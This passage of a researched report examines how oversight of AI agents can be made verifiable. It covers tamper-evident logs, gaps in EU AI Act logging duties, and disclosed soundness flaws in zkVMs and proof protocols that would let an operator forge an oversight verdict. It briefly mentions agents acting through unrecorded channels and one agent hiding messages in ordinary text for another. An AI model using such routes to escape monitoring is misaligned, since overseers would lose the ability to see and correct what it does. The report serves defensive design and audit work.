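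An operator who can renumber every entry afterwards can easily fake consecutive numbers. To prevent this, the recorders would keep their signing keys in protected hardware and continuously publish the roots of their logs. The operator would then have to remove an entry before anyone outside had seen a root that included it. Removing the last entries of a session also leaves no gap in the numbering, unless the recorder always finishes with a numbered closing entry.

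The customer could use the same idea to check that she receives a verdict for every session she orders. If she numbered each session, a missing verdict would leave a gap in her list. She would not learn about sessions that the operator ran without telling her.

Numbering reveals only the loss of something that was recorded. An action that bypasses all five points never gets a number, so it leaves no gap. Sardianos and colleagues give the examples of a side effect that no recorder covers and a message that one agent hides in ordinary text for another. They would require the deployer to publish, before the system starts, a list of the channels it records and those it is known not to record. The customer could read the list before signing a contract and ask why, for example, direct database connections were not on it.

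Sardianos and colleagues also consider recorders that cooperate with the suspect. They conclude that no design can defeat such a recorder within a single organization; other organizations' records can only contradict it. The researchers would therefore allow a finding to name a responsible party only if independent recorders in separate organizations support it. HANSARD is still only a design, and they leave open whether a busy system could handle the overhead of recording at all five points.

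Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. They state that their recorder protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that it receives all of them. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace, and an operator can withhold a single event from a batch without breaking the chain of roots. If the blockchain is unavailable, the agent continues and the recorder anchors its events later, whereas Muruaga's system would stop the agent if the gateway lost its store. Many businesses would prefer the agent to continue, but an operator could then cause an outage to gain time to edit the log.

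All these designs therefore depend on listing the ways an agent can act and having someone other than the operator watch them. In the billing case, the database's login records would show the agent's login whichever program it used. If someone other than the operator kept those records, the customer would probably learn more from them than from another layer of hashes over the operator's log.

### What the EU AI Act requires

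Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao and colleagues, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Some papers, including Zhang's, still give the original date of August 2026, which the EU has since postponed.

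The article does not require an independent recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it also doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering, and Zhao and colleagues note that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system. Sardianos and colleagues observe that the Act's duties are based on the assumption that an operator controls its own logs. An operator could therefore probably comply with a log that it alone writes and stores.

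A draft internet standard on authorization for agents, which Zhao and colleagues review, requires audit records that reveal tampering. The draft creates no legal duty, and none of the fields it requires would reveal an event that nobody recorded.

The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. Sardianos and colleagues consider this short, because intruders can go unnoticed for a long time and lawsuits take years. They suggest keeping the published roots much longer than the logs themselves, which would take little storage because a root is only a few dozen bytes. An investigator could later use an old root to confirm that a surviving copy of the log is genuine, but could not recover a lost log from the root.

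An agent that repairs billing code probably doesn't count as high-risk under the Act, in which case Article 12 would not apply to it. A customer who wanted an independent recorder would have to ask for one in the contract.

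## Faults found in proof systems

The customer in the billing case accepts a valid receipt because a false statement should have only a negligible chance of passing. That assurance depends on theorems that limit how often a cheating prover passes random checks, a protocol that turns those checks into a proof anyone can verify, and code that implements the protocol. Since the start of 2025, researchers have found weaknesses in all three, most of them in the code.

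Nobody knows how often proof software has accepted a false statement. A forged proof passes the same check as a genuine one, and private inputs make a forgery even harder to notice. On a blockchain, someone would probably notice the theft of money eventually, but a false "clear" from an oversight system leaves no such trace. The evidence therefore consists mainly of flaws that could have let false statements through.

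### A missing equation

The main survey of faults in proof systems, *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), collected 141 vulnerabilities reported from 2018 to 2024 in systems that use SNARKs, a family of short proofs that a verifier can check without interacting with the prover. Of these, 124 threatened soundness (a false claim could pass verification), 14 could make honest proofs fail, and 3 could reveal private inputs. Ninety-nine of the vulnerabilities were in circuits, the systems of equations that describe a computation, and 95 of those arose because the circuit had too few constraints.

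A missing constraint can let an operator prove a wrong verdict, as the toy verdict rule shows. The program hashes the observations to check them against *K*₁, and it also copies each severity into the column *s*, where the rule reads it. If the programmer forgets to require that the two severities be equal, the operator can hash the genuine observations, with a severity of 4 at step 41, but write 2 in column *s*. With *h*, *b* and *a* all set to 0 in that row, every remaining constraint holds for "clear", and the proof verifies. Adding the equation *s* − *s′* = 0, where *s′* is the severity in the committed observations, fixes the fault.

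Ordinary tests would probably miss this, because an honest prover copies the severity correctly and always gets the right verdict. To find the flaw, a tester has to change the private values and see whether the proof still passes.

The most common cause in the survey, with 34 cases, was a mistake in translating a program's logic into equations. In another 25, developers failed to constrain an input, as in the example above. In 14 more, the program computed a value correctly but no equation forced the prover to use it.

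These counts don't give a failure rate. Chaliasos and colleagues relied mostly on audit reports. Of the 107 reports, 75 described flaws specific to SNARKs, and many of the flaws came without a demonstration that anyone could exploit them. The researchers knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack at the time.

An operator that uses a zkVM doesn't write constraints for its verdict rules, so it can't forget one. But its proofs depend on the zkVM developer's constraints for the virtual processor, and a mistake in those constraints can affect every program that runs on it.

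### Flaws in RISC Zero and SP1

Garden names both RISC Zero and SP1 as the zkVM behind Mnemom's proofs. The developers of both have disclosed soundness flaws since 2025.

| Disclosed | zkVM | What a dishonest prover might have done | Repaired in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | SP1 | Pass off part of a run as the whole run | 4.0.0 |
| June 2025 | RISC Zero | Prove wrong results for many basic instructions | 2.1.0 |
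| August 2025 | RISC Zero | Prove wrong results for some divisions | 2.2.0 |
| October 2025 | RISC Zero | Run its own code inside someone else's program | 2.3.2 and 3.0.3 |
| April 2026 | SP1 | Build an invalid partial proof into an accepted final proof | 6.1.0 |

The June flaw was a missing constraint on instructions that combine two stored numbers. HackenProof's *Circuit Breaker* gives the example of an accepted proof that dividing 7 by 5 leaves a remainder of 0. A verdict program would use these instructions to add up the weights. RISC Zero rated the flaw critical in its advisory, GitHub's *zkVM Underconstrained Vulnerability* (2025), but the same entry was scored "low" under the standard severity formula, so a customer who read only high-severity alerts would have missed it.

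Customers who installed version 2.1.0 to fix the June flaw still had the August one. According to GitHub's *RISC Zero Underconstrained Vulnerability* (2025), the circuit allowed two answers to some divisions of signed numbers, only one of them correct, and didn't properly constrain division by zero.

The October flaw is probably the most troubling for oversight. According to OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, whoever ran a program could write to any location in its memory and so make it execute other code. In the billing case, the operator runs the program, so it could choose the verdict with its own code and the receipt would still show the image ID of the audited verdict program. The proof system and circuits needed no change, according to GitLab's advisory, but developers had to rebuild their programs and give verifiers the new image IDs.

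*SP1 Security Update*, by Guibas, describes three flaws in SP1 that his company, Succinct, repaired in January 2025. The one in the table could have let a prover attach a false public output to an unfinished run. Another was in Plonky3, a library that SP1 depends on. The software left some of the prover's claims out of the hash that determines the next random question, so a prover could have adjusted those claims after learning the question. The repair hashes the claims first. The third was a missing check in code that two firms had already audited. LambdaClass, one of the groups that examined SP1, says in *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* that a prover could generate false proofs by combining two flaws.

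The April 2026 flaw was in the step that combines partial proofs. Succinct rated its severity high, according to GitHub's *SP1 V6 Recursion Circuit Row-Count Binding Gap* (2026), although nobody had demonstrated a complete forgery.

Other proof systems have had similar problems. In *Breaking Jolt's Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim*, a researcher at the security firm zkSecurity reports forging a proof for Jolt, another zkVM, of a run that never happened. The verifier did not check that two values were equal, and Jolt's developers added the check after a private warning.

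AI systems now find some of these flaws. Sun (2026), in *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor*, reports that his company's tool found a soundness flaw in the prover that secures Starknet, a blockchain with $400 million in user assets, and confirmed it by forging a proof. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, used a specialized tool to find a critical flaw in a library for programs that run on OpenVM. General-purpose language models had reported many problems in the same code, but none were exploitable. The specialized tool ran for over nine hours, and people then had to confirm the result.

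The OpenVM flaw affected only programs that used the library for checking equations behind some signatures and proofs. A simple verdict program does not need this library, but one that checks a privacy officer's signed judgements might, depending on the type of signature.

### When the program is built around the hash

Even perfect code can run a protocol with a weakness. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published an attack on a well-known protocol that uses the Fiat–Shamir method, in which a hash replaces the verifier's random questions. (Soukhanov was also one of the two people who found the Plonky3 flaw, which was an ordinary coding mistake.)

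Designers usually justify Fiat–Shamir by treating the hash function's outputs as random. But a hash function is itself a computation, so a prover can build it into the computation being proved. Three researchers did this for GKR, a protocol that checks a computation layer by layer from the output back to the input. Some provers for language models work in a similar way. The researchers designed a computation for which they could get the verifier to accept a proof of a false result. Replacing the hash function doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can design a new computation around the replacement.

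They also showed that for any program, there is another that gives the same correct outputs but for which a false proof passes. Testing the second program on sample inputs would therefore not reveal the problem.

The result shows that treating the hash as random can fail for a protocol that people use, not only for artificial examples. The attack requires a calculation designed for it, so it doesn't give a forger a way to attack every existing program. The result also doesn't show that RISC Zero or SP1 accepts false proofs. In a zkVM, the operator chooses the program, but the developer fixes the equations for the processor.

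Oversight customers have some reason to care, because the operator may write the verdict program and also benefit from a false verdict. They should insist on a short program from an independent author, or at least an independent review of the source. The reviewer can't reject a program just for containing a hash function, since the verdict program needs one to check the commitments.

### Security levels based on a conjecture

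A zkVM's security level also depends on FRI, which tests whether the committed tables come from low-degree polynomials. Researchers have not settled how often one of FRI's random comparisons misses a bad table, which is a question about Reed–Solomon codes, a type of error-correcting code.

The established proofs guarantee only that a comparison misses a bad table with a probability of at most about √ρ, where ρ is the trace's length divided by the table's length. Many designers relied on a conjecture that the probability is about ρ. This accounts for the two figures in Bruestle and Gafni's design, where ρ is 1/4 and there are 50 comparisons. The chance that all 50 miss a bad table is (1/2)⁵⁰ = 2⁻⁵⁰ under the proven bound and (1/4)⁵⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under the conjecture.

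So the proven security level, in bits, is half the conjectured one. In late 2025, researchers disproved the strongest version of the conjecture. Kadianakis (2025) warns in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might really have 80. In the 50-comparison example, 80 bits would mean that each comparison misses about 33% of the time instead of 25%. The designers could restore 100 bits by using 63 comparisons, or 100 comparisons if they relied only on the proven bound, but the proofs would be longer.

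Disproving the conjecture doesn't provide a way to forge a proof, and weaker versions of it may still be true. At the speed RISC Zero assumes in its estimate for 2⁹⁶ attempts, 2⁸⁰ attempts would take a million high-end graphics cards about a year and a half. At $2.50 per card per hour, that would cost over $30 billion, which no operator would spend to save a contract. In the worst case, where somebody discovers an attack as strong as the proven bound allows, a forgery would take 2⁵⁰ attempts, which a single card could make in about 12 hours.

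For most oversight customers, a drop from 100 bits of security to 80 is less worrying than a missing constraint, which might let a forger succeed on the first attempt.

### Targets, audits and machine-checked proofs

The Ethereum Foundation wants stronger guarantees because a forged proof could let a thief create money on its blockchain. In July 2025, it set a target of 128 bits but would accept 100 for the first months, and it postponed stricter rules on conjectures (Ethereum Foundation, 2025). In December, Kadianakis announced targets that count only proven security: 100 bits by the end of May 2026 and 128 by the end of that year. The limit on the size of final proofs also falls, from 600 KiB to 300, although higher security usually makes proofs longer. Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026), in *zkEVM Security Sprint*, later moved the last deadline to early December 2026.

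Developers enter their system's parameters in soundcalc, a public tool that estimates the system's security from the latest mathematical results. The Ethereum Foundation also asks each team to document how its system splits up a program, handles memory and combines partial proofs. A system built from sound parts can still be unsound, as SP1's April 2026 flaw showed. The security argument due in December will assume that the code implements each part correctly, so it can't replace an audit.

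The teams had met the foundation's speed target by December 2025. Kadianakis reports that the time to prove an Ethereum block had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds. The security deadlines are requests to developers, so a zkVM released after a deadline may not meet the security target. A customer should look up the soundcalc figure for the exact version that produced her receipts.

zkSecurity's 2026 audit of OpenVM 2.0 shows how much work a thorough review takes. Two consultants spent four weeks on the proof system and the code that verifies proofs inside other proofs, and three further phases of two weeks each covered other parts. The auditors looked for the type of mistake found in Plonky3, and confirmed that every value on which a random question depends enters the hash first. They also required the proof system to withstand a computation that an attacker had designed, which is the right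 standard for an operator that writes its own verdict program.

The OpenVM audit report lists the exact code versions audited and what the auditors left out. During the audit, the developers merged changes from another release, and the auditors checked where those changes came from but not what they did. A customer who knows only that OpenVM "has been audited" would not know about these limits.

Audits and automated tools also find different faults. Code4rena (2025) ran a month-long public competition that found eight vulnerabilities in Succinct's code. Veridise's Picus tool, which searches for missing constraints, found RISC Zero's August flaw. The developer of Airbender, another zkVM, later hired Veridise for two months of tool-based checks, described in the firm's *Tool Engagement Report* (2026).

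Mathematical proofs checked by software can rule out missing constraints in the parts they cover. In October 2025 Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced such proofs for 62 instructions in SP1 Hypercube, a newer design. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explains that the theorem for addition applies to every possible row of 34 numbers in the trace. If the row satisfies the constraints, is not padding and starts from the correct state, then the result matches the official RISC-V specification. Nobody could prove the corresponding theorem for a circuit that allows two answers to the same division.

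Each theorem covers a single instruction. The proofs assume that the links between instructions, the memory and some lookup tables work correctly, and they don't cover the step that combines partial proofs, where the April 2026 flaw was.

Gunton also describes a fault in one of the 62 instructions, a jump that the specification requires to round odd addresses down to even ones. SP1 omits this step. The proof assumes the address is already a multiple of four, so it didn't expose the omission. A standard set of 64 tests did, and SP1 passed 62 of them. The fault stops SP1 from proving some correct runs but doesn't make it accept false ones, and compilers rarely produce such jumps.

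### What the customer should ask for

The customer first needs the name and exact version of the zkVM behind each receipt, because the versions with known flaws are public. RISC Zero disabled its affected verifiers on blockchains and Succinct froze its own, but nobody can do this for a customer who runs a verifier on her own computer. Succinct told its known customers about the January 2025 flaws through GitHub and Telegram, and Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* reports complaints that Succinct should have been more open. The customer in the billing case deals with the operator, not Succinct, so her contract should require the operator to forward every security notice promptly.

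She should also ask how many bits of security are proven and how many depend on a conjecture. An audit report should name the version she relies on and cover the verifier, the combining of proofs and the processor's instructions. For an important contract, she could ask for each verdict to be proved on two zkVMs, so that a forger would need a flaw in both. The two zkVMs should share as little code as possible. SP1 and OpenVM would be a poor pair because both use parts of Plonky3.

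Finally, she needs a way to recheck old verdicts when someone discovers a flaw. The old verifier would accept the same forgeries again, so the operator should keep the observations, the rules and the random numbers used to make *K*₁ and *K*₂, and prove the old verdicts again with the repaired proof system. If the customer has kept both commitments, the operator can't substitute different data. Proving the verdicts again would be cheap at Garden's price per proof. An auditor who may see the data could also open the commitments and apply the rules directly, without a zkVM.

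A verdict can be rechecked only while the data exists. Session observations may contain personal information that the operator has promised to delete, so the contract should specify how long the operator must keep the observations and how both sides will treat a verdict that nobody can recheck.
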